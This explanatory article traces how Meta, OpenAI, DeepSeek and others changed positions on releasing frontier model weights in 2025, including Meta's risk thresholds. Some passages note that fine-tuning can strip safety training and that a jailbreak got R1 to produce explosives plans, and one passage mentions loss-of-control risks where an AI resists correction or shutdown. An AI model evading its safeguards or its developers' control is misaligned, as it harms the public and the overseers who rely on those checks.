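# How positions on releasing frontier AI model weights shifted in 2025

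## Open weights and the positions held at the end of 2024

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The company that trained the model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Companies, scientists and governments have argued for several years over whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Publication gives many people a useful technology, and nobody can take it back afterwards. In 2025 several parties changed their positions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and the largest American company to champion release, became more guarded about its future models, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. How far each company moved depends on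 its position at the end of 2024, which in both cases was more complicated than its reputation suggested.

### What a developer gives up

During training, a program adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. From then on the weights determine how the model responds to an input. Whoever has them, plus the code for running them, has the working model. A US government report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), goes through what follows when a developer lets them out. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department.)

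Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private machine or rented servers without sending data to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, for example text in a language the original handles badly. Other methods, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, need no new data. All of this takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to grow.

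A developer that releases a model's weights loses control that it would keep over a closed model, which customers can reach only through an app or a programming interface (API). It cannot recall the weights. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, could take a file down, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The developer also cannot patch a flaw in other people's copies, monitor their use, or cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. Safety training does not make up for this loss of control, because anyone who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning.

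Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by wording requests to evade them ("jailbreaking") or by fine-tuning the model through the API, which some developers allow. But the developer can screen what customers send, notice abuse and respond.

Companies often stretch the term "open source" to cover releases of model weights. In software, it means that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute the source code. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the training code and training data, which most companies that publish weights withhold. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, on terms that let anyone use the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition.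 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that their licence was very permissive, except that the largest companies had to make a deal with Meta before reselling the model.

The American trade association SIIA (2024) cited a seven-step scale of openness, from fully closed models, through API access and then weights alone, to weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. An open-weight model is ordinarily one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the data or the training code. Zuckerberg and his critics nearly always mean this kind of model when they argue about "open source" AI.

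### Marginal and absolute risk

People who agree on all of that can still disagree about whether a particular release is dangerous, because some consider its absolute risk and others its marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks.

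Suppose anyone can already download a model that correctly answers 60 out of 100 practical questions about growing a dangerous virus, and a new model answers 62. The new model's absolute risk may be serious, but its marginal risk is close to zero, so a developer who decides by marginal risk will release its weights. If each later model answers two more questions than the last, the same reasoning permits every release, and by the tenth the freely available models answer 80.

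NTIA chose marginal risk as its measure and defined it narrowly. A risk from open-weight models counted only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from smaller models, from other technology, and from weights already in circulation. The agency added that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. It also admitted that researchers mostly study models after their release, so proof that a model was too dangerous to publish may emerge only once people have it.

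### Zuckerberg's letter and his reservations

Zuckerberg made the fullest case for release in July 2024, in an open letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", which accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had, with the free Linux overtaking the proprietary versions of Unix that big computer companies had each built. Developers, he argued, want to fine-tune models for their own purposes, keep their data private, pay less, and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the terms. Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its main business, and it did not want to depend on a rival's platform again, as it had on Apple's.

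He claimed that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them and because, if AI was widespread, large institutions with a lot of computing power could hold small bad actors in check. He also thought that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them, since a capable state could steal the weights. He thought it would mainly leave a few companies and governments with all the power.

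*Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), an AFP report in The Star, said sceptics believed Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving a powerful model away. Zuckerberg had spoken openly about the commercial benefits on the podcast. He recalled that Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres, that the industry had standardised on them, and that the resulting fall in prices had saved Meta billions of dollars. He said Meta would save billions again if outsiders found a way to run Llama 10 per cent more cheaply.

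In the same interview, three months before his enthusiastic letter, Zuckerberg expressed two reservations about releasing models. One was about capability. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he told the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel. He said Meta would not release a model if there were some qualitative change in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. Patel asked what such a change would look like. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract, and said that whether Meta could mitigate a model's behaviour mattered more than the behaviour itself.

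Patel then objected that if the mitigation was fine-tuning, the next person could fine-tune it away, and he asked what would happen when a model could tell someone why their smallpox sample failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue, but replied that one institution with an AI far stronger than everyone else's might be at least as dangerous. He also argued that widely shared AI would make the world's systems more secure, much as open-source software had improved computer security. Patel doubted that bioweapons work like software security, and Zuckerberg conceded that he did not know whether they do. He thought developers could try to leave certain knowledge out of a model, but that a sufficiently bad actor with no opposing AI to balance them "could be a risk".

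His other reservation was about money. Asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he answered, "As long as it's helping us." He pointed out that Meta released infrastructure and had never released the code of a product like Instagram. He could imagine the model becoming more of the product itself, in which case Meta would be commoditising its own business by releasing it, but he did not think that had happened yet.

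Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything, so the caution Meta announced in July 2025 did not break a promise. But at the end of 2024, withholding a model was still hypothetical. He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models for the foreseeable future, and Meta had no written rule for when it would stop. Patel suggested that it adopt one, as other laboratories had. Zuckerberg called that a fair point but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and incitement to violence.

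### The scientists

By then, the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks had publicly fallen out over these questions. In autumn 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted an appeal to colleagues to speak up if they did not believe in extinction scenarios or thought open-source platforms were the best way to make AI safe. That November, Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* described an argument on X between LeCun, who considered the risks of AI overhyped, and Geoffrey Hinton, who mocked him for it.

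LeCun was confident because he thought language models could not plan or properly understand the physical world, and so were nowhere near the kind of system that could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and the teaching company Coursera, reached a similar policy for a different reason. He compared AI models to motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should deal with the bomb. Both men wanted governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. In 2024 both opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it that September. Regulating applications works well where somebody has to build a product before harm can occur, but less well where a model could coach a would-be poisoner through an ordinary chat,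 because there is no separate application to regulate.

*AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says in call to ban open-source* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, at a conference in Toronto in February 2024, compared open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. He had given up on slowing AI research because the economic incentives were too strong, and instead urged regulators to stop the open release of large language models. He held the same view in December, when he was in Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in Physics. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he calls releasing the weights of large models "crazy". He expected that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid, so that one deranged person could cause endless chaos, and that fine-tuning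 published weights would make this easier.

Yoshua Bengio's objection was more conditional. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he accepted that open release might currently do more good than harm to safety, because academics needed models to study and those models were apparently not yet strong enough to be catastrophic. He objected to openly releasing systems at or above human level. He argued that nobody would think it wise to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus just because sharing knowledge is usually good.

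Bengio also answered Zuckerberg's argument that many well-meaning people with AI would outmatch a few bad ones. He replied that this depends on whether defence is as easy as attack. Someone with a bioweapon can prepare in secret and release everything at once, while the defender is still looking for a cure. Zuckerberg had admitted to being unsure about this case, so the two were closer on the facts than their slogans suggest. Bengio shared the worry about concentrated power, but he wanted to address it by giving outside interests a say in running the few companies able to build such systems, and by giving trusted researchers controlled access to the code. He thought democratic governments, not chief executives, should decide the limits on release.

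### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI kept its flagship models closed but never opposed open weights in principle. OpenAI (2024) described this history in a March 2024 comment to NTIA. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages, and published the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse. A year later it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through an API. It said at the time that sales would help pay for research and that an API would let it respond to misuse in a way that published weights would not. GPT-4 was closed as well. OpenAI did publish the weights of other kinds of models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but it had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 in January 2025.

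OpenAI could defend its closed approach by citing a case in which it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI would not have been able to see their activity.

OpenAI's comment also said that a rigorous test of any open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. Since such a person can often remove a developer's safeguards, reducing the risk of a dangerous release might mean strengthening defenses outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. At that point OpenAI did not rate even its strongest models as especially risky, so the problem had little practical effect.

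Anthropic, whose Claude models have always been closed, held a position close to Bengio's. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) grants that the vast majority of existing systems, and perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly, but argues that norms at the frontier would have to change if later models proved capable of serious harm. To release such a model openly, a developer would have to train it against the misuse and then make that training resist fine-tuning, which Anthropic described as very costly. The company acknowledged that it was not impartial, since it sold proprietary systems, and asked for legitimate third parties to set the tests for both open and closed models.

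### The US government's advice

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required the report, and the agency had received 332 public comments. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

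NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict them for the time being. It said the government should collect evidence on dangerous capabilities, decide in advance which findings would count as a warning, and measure how long capabilities of the best closed models take to appear in open ones. This lag would give the government early warning, since open models would probably be able to do whatever closed models could within months or years. If the risks grew, the government could still restrict access to a model. One reason NTIA did not ask for restrictions was its judgement that no model of mid-2024, open or closed, gave someone trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more help than the internet already did.

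## DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's decision to release weights, January to July 2025

NTIA had expected open models to match the best closed ones within months or years. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well on published tests as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The lag was about five weeks measured from the version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison, dated 17 December 2024, and about four months measured from OpenAI's first preview of o1 in September 2024.

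### What R1 was and how it compared with o1

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, trying approaches, checking them and sometimes starting again. OpenAI had not published its method for training o1, but DeepSeek published its method for training R1. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with V3, a large model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each question. For a maths problem, the program compared the final answer with the known solution, and for a coding problem, it ran the code against test cases. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights to make attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and those below it less likely.

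DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, without showing it how to reason. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the reasoning it wrote out grew much longer. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding rounds of training on more readable examples.

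The table gives some of the results that Guo and colleagues reported for the two models. The Codeforces figure is the share of human competitors each model beat, and the others are percentages of correct answers or solved tasks.

| Test | Subject | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 96.6 | 96.3 |
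| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that o1 was ahead of R1 in six of the 11 results that DeepSeek reported for both models. It suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish scores that favor their own models. DeepSeek had trouble accessing OpenAI's API from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing o1 itself. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, provided a less biased comparison. On 24 January, after adjusting for length and formatting, it ranked R1 joint first with o1 and an experimental Google model.

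### Licence and price

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material with almost no conditions. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users. DeepSeek also told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had already done this with six smaller models, two of them versions of Llama, which it fine-tuned on R1's training examples and published.

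R1 was still not open source in the strict sense, because DeepSeek did not release the training data. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum noted in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* that the MIT licence alone did not meet the organisation's definition.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 through its own API, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1 (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Input prices were $0.55 and $15, according to S&P Global, which added that cost had become the leading factor when businesses chose between AI projects. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one, and doubted that R1 was a much more efficient model. Because the weights were public, other companies could also run R1 and sell access to it.

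The training costs drew even more attention. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $5 million on computing for V3 and $1 million on turning it into R1. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 for the second step. These figures exclude salaries and experiments, so they understate the full cost of developing R1. Epoch AI found them plausible and judged DeepSeek to be around six months behind the leading American laboratories in the efficiency of its software.

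### The effect on the American argument

After R1's release, anyone could download a near-frontier model, and the US could not recall it by law. Americans who wanted to restrict open weights could no longer assume that restrictions at home would keep such models out of general circulation. A new American release no stronger than R1 would add little risk. If American companies kept their weights closed, businesses and researchers who wanted to run a model on their own machines would have a good reason to build on a Chinese one.

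Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when combined with a separate risk control system. They acknowledged that a jailbreak could get the model to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. R1 therefore weakened the argument that one more release would increase risk, but it also added to the absolute risk that people such as Hinton had warned about.

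### "The wrong side of history"

On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues took questions from Reddit users. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* (Sherrer, 2025) prints Altman's full reply. He wrote that OpenAI was discussing it, and that "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said the company needed to work out a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there shared his view, and "it's also not our current highest priority".

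The phrase expressed one man's opinion, given in answer to a question about research as well as weights, and he did not say what the mistake had been. People often quote it without the rest of his answer, which makes it sound like an admission by the company. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said in the same discussion that OpenAI was considering more releases but had made no final decision. According to a TechCrunch extract on Slashdot, Weil had in mind older models that were no longer state of the art.

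Another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed Altman's plans for future models. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would make better ones, but "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years".

OpenAI had been hiding most of the reasoning its reasoning models produced, but Altman promised to show a more detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us". According to Epoch AI, a company might want to hide this reasoning because a limited amount of fine-tuning on it is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, as DeepSeek had found. R1 probably influenced OpenAI's policy on weights too, given the timing, but Altman did not say so.

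### An announcement and two delays

OpenAI's priorities had changed by 31 March, when Altman announced on X that the company would release an open-weight language model with reasoning "in the coming months". According to VentureBeat, he said the company had thought about it for a long time but other things had come first. "Now it feels important to do," he said. He compared the model's reasoning to o3-mini's, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025).

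OpenAI had not decided what the model should be. It used a form on its website, *Open model feedback*, to ask developers, researchers and the wider public which open models they had used and what they wanted from a new one. It also planned events in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region where developers could try early prototypes. Many people mocked the form, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, interpreted it in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* as an honest attempt to learn which uses an API served badly.

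At the same time, according to TechRepublic's *Developers Wanted*, Altman promised that OpenAI would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify models by dangerous capability. He said it would also do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release".

OpenAI revised that policy in mid-April. Previously, it would not release a model it judged above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The new *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" its risks. That is much harder to do for published weights than for an API, so OpenAI might be able to sell API access to a model that scored High but not publish its weights.

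Altman had been aiming to release the open-weight model in June. That month he said to expect it "later this summer but not June". According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, he gave as his reason that OpenAI's researchers had come up with something he thought would be worth the wait.

On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman wrote that OpenAI was delaying it to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. In the same post, quoted by Gizmodo, he said he trusted the community to build great things with the model, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He added, "This is new for us and we want to get it right." Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal and said the company had a high bar for an open release. According to The Decoder's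 *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it retires old models on its API.

Some delay for testing was consistent with what OpenAI had told NTIA in 2024 about malicious modification. Before releasing the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning a version for harm.

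### Reasons given and reasons inferred

OpenAI said publicly that it released the model to widen access, meet demand and promote American technology. When the model came out, Altman said he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and hoped it would lead to new research and products. He also welcomed the idea of people everywhere building on open AI technology made in America, as Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described open models as complementary to its paid products.

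On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance of open and closed models for "democratic AI" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. Open models would spread American tools among the world's developers, he argued, while closed models would protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse.

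Outsiders put more weight on business reasons. For *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, Goldman (2025) interviewed Naveen Rao, an AI executive at the software company Databricks, who did not think the plan was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. He saw value moving from the models to the systems that businesses build around them. A bank may refuse to let customer data leave its own machines, and a factory may want AI in equipment with no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to offer either. Rao said that if OpenAI kept ignoring such users, it would lose "influence, goodwill, and community innovation", much of it to Meta. Altman also seemed to have Meta in mind, since he promised on X not to do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users.

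Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, added that an open model could help OpenAI sell its other services by letting it take on projects that ran partly in its cloud and partly on a customer's own hardware. Google already offered both closed Gemini models and smaller, open Gemma models.

Rao also predicted that OpenAI would choose a model that was "big—but not too big", because it could not afford to give away a rival to its own paid products. He seems to have been right. The larger gpt-oss model ran on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip and the smaller one on a good laptop, while the much stronger GPT-5 was about to go on sale.

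These commercial motives are inferences, but OpenAI's 2024 comment to NTIA had listed brand, recruitment and attracting developers among the reasons other companies published weights. The motives are also compatible with the reasons OpenAI gave in public, since a company can want the world to build on American models and want those models to be its own. The national argument explains less about the timing, because Chinese companies had published capable models before 2025, although in January one of them had nearly caught up with OpenAI for the first time.

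### Whether OpenAI had changed its mind about danger

There is little evidence that OpenAI had come to see published weights as less dangerous. Altman did not mention danger in his Reddit answer. He promised more testing than usual in his March post and postponed the launch for testing in his July post, and Lehane was still defending closed models as a protection against misuse. In Rao's summary, OpenAI was saying that open release was still really dangerous but that the company needed the community around it.

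OpenAI also continued to withhold its most valued technology, including GPT-4o, the o-series reasoning models, the coming GPT-5, and the training data and methods behind them. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that the architecture of gpt-oss used only publicly known components. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this was the best a company could do if it wanted to be useful to the public without leaking its intellectual property. This approach also made the release less at odds with OpenAI's earlier statement that Chinese companies would use any open release to improve their own models. They could download gpt-oss, but they would learn much less from it than from the weights of o1.

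OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, although Weil had raised the idea of opening older models. It is hard to see what marginal risk those weights would have posed by then, since R1, whose weights were already public, beat even the much stronger GPT-4o on all but two tests in DeepSeek's comparison. It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted to protect trade secrets or saw little benefit in releasing an obsolete model than that it considered GPT-3.5 too dangerous to release.

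## Meta's February 2025 rules on which models it would not release

In April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Meta write down when it would stop releasing models, but Zuckerberg did not agree to do so. Meta made that promise a month later, when it and 15 other companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the developer reduced them, and to explain what they would do at those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company promised to publish its rules before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

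Meta published its rules, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February, about a week before that summit and two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. According to Techzine's *Meta will not disclose high-risk and highly critical AI models*, experts saw the framework as a response to criticism of Meta's open releases, and DeepSeek may also have prompted it. The criticism and DeepSeek may both have affected the wording, but Meta had agreed to the deadline eight months before R1 came out.

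### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta (2025) starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways that particular kinds of people might use a model to cause it. For each scenario, it gives examples of enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need.

One outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practices. In the threat scenario, an AI system gets into the network, then finds and steals valuable data, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. The enabling capability is being able to reliably solve complex "capture the flag" challenges, a type of hacking exercise, as well as a professional.

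The framework covers six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. Besides the break-in, the cybersecurity outcomes are the automated exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The first weapons outcome is people with little or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. The other two are highly skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones, and such groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

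Meta included only outcomes that met four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, at that cost, or with that level of skill) using existing tools and resources.
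- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to put them right.

These criteria exclude any harm that builds slowly and that people can partly repair, however large it is. They also exclude any harm that criminals can already cause just as cheaply.

Most companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes such capability thresholds as the most common type for biological risks. Meta preferred to define its thresholds by outcomes because the same capability can help a researcher or an attacker, and because the disasters worth preventing change less than the technology does.

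Meta tests models in stages, first choosing comparable models, its own and other companies', to estimate what the new model should be able to do. It then tests an early version for the enabling capabilities. If the model performs well enough on them, Meta tests whether it could enable the threat scenario, taking account of the software tools an attacker might add; otherwise, Meta continues training and monitoring the model. Meta may also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group who do not. Under the framework, experts interpret the test results, contrary to Techzine's report that expert judgement replaced empirical testing.

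### The three thresholds

After testing, Meta assigns the model to one of three thresholds. OpenAI also has thresholds named High and Critical, but defines them differently.

| Threshold | Meta's finding | Consequence | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
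| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario but does not enable one in full | Do not release | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release plan |

A model gives significant uplift if it makes people much better at key tasks in a threat scenario. Meta's definition of "uniquely enable" is far more demanding, because it requires that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. For example, a model gives amateurs uplift if it greatly improves their chances of carrying out a difficult laboratory procedure that they might have managed anyway. It uniquely enables them if they would certainly have failed without it.

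It can be hard to tell uplift from unique enablement, because Meta defines its outcomes partly by cost and skill. Suppose a model cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000. It gives uplift to anyone with $1 million, but it uniquely enables the attack for anyone who has only $100,000. Meta would have to choose between these descriptions, and its choice could determine whether it stopped developing the model or only withheld it.

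Meta can also move a model down from Critical to High. Each threat scenario covers one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so when a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers to that catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a scenario to the framework and tests the model again, which can lead to the lower rating. Otherwise, development stays on hold until Meta has adequate mitigations. Checking for other barriers makes sense, but the procedure also lets Meta change the test after seeing the result.

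The planned form of release also matters. Meta's examples of mitigations are fine-tuning, filtering misuse, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking some locations, and releasing in stages. Most of these work much better on a service that Meta runs than on published weights, so Meta could reasonably rate a model High for open release and Moderate for use inside its own products.

### How another company's release changes the result

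Suppose Meta tests a new model against the scenario in which small groups with little skill carry out complex biological laboratory work. No comparable open model exists. In an uplift study, 10 of 100 control groups complete the work, compared with 40 of 100 groups with the model. (These figures are invented, as Meta gives none.) Meta would probably consider this a significant uplift, rate the model High and not release it. If no control group had succeeded, there would have been a case for rating it Critical.

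Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model before Meta runs the study. The control groups can use that model, because Meta defines them as people with access only to existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". With it, 39 out of 100 control groups succeed, compared with 40 out of 100 groups using Meta's model, whose capabilities have not changed. The uplift has fallen from 30 groups to one, so Meta can rate its model Moderate and release it. The Critical rating no longer applies either, because the scenario would occur without Meta's model.

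A rival's release could even remove an outcome from Meta's framework. If people can bring the outcome about with existing tools, it is no longer net new, and Meta says it may drop outcomes that stop meeting its criteria. Meta's own earlier releases also count as existing AI models, so each one can raise the baseline for the next.

Meta is measuring marginal risk here, as NTIA did. This is harder to justify if the rival's model is closed and its developer blocks dangerous requests, because then the public cannot get the same help from it. The framework does not specify which models a control group should use or whether their safeguards should be in place, so Meta could choose a strict baseline but does not have to. The choice already mattered when Meta published the framework, because R1's weights were public and a control group could have used them.

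For one of its thresholds, Anthropic measured a model's help with weapons against the online resources of 2023, so a rival's later release would not change the baseline. This baseline appears in an extract in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They warn that standards could weaken across the industry if several companies measure their risks against one another. Meta later changed its definition of "net new" in the successor document, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which uses what people could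 do without general-purpose AI as the baseline.

### Who decides

The example assumes that the 30-group uplift is significant. In a footnote, Meta admits that the science of evaluation is not yet robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". It says the same about deciding when a model is good enough at the enabling capabilities. In both cases, experts discuss the evidence and reach a judgement. Outsiders take part in the uplift assessment where Meta considers it appropriate.

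The research or product teams then review the risk that remains after mitigation, and a leadership team approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. "Senior-level decision-makers" give final approval to the uplift assessment. Meta does not name them or give their job titles, and it does not give anyone outside the company a veto. It also says it will weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below Critical. That category includes High models, so this passage seems to conflict with the flat instruction not to release them.

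At Seoul, the companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Meta's staff can do this under the framework, but outsiders would struggle to without a figure for significant uplift or access to Meta's deliberations.

### A commitment to keep releasing

In the framework, Meta said, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", and repeated Zuckerberg's argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Meta wrote in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post announcing the framework, that open-sourcing AI was "not optional" and was essential to America's lead in technology. Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence, published almost six months later, was more guarded.

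Meta's position had changed since April 2024, when Zuckerberg could not say what sort of capability would make him hold a model back. In February 2025, the company described six outcomes and said in writing that it would not release a model that gave significant help towards any of them.

### Reception

Some AI safety researchers were pleased because they had expected a weaker commitment from Meta. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's acknowledgement that some models might be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" after the company's campaign for open source. But the group noted that Meta had already promised at Seoul to set such limits.

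The group also criticized the word "uniquely" as ambiguous, asking whether a model would still count if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same thing. Meta partly answers this in its glossary, which excludes scenarios that would occur anyway, but this confirms that the Critical threshold is narrow. The group also objected that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities for a threat before it met the threshold for certain mitigations, so one that helped with a single important step might escape them. This fairly describes Meta's initial screening, but the High threshold is broader and could cover a model that greatly improved performance on one key task.

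Another objection was that Meta considered only misuse by people. It had no threshold for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. According to METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several others had thresholds for risks such as automated AI research, autonomous replication or deception by a model. Meta mentioned automated AI research and deception only as things that could make a model more capable or its test results less reliable.

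The Center for AI Policy also pointed out that no American law required Meta to follow its own rules. California later passed such a law, SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published framework. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A violation by Meta would be difficult to prove because its policy depends so much on judgement.

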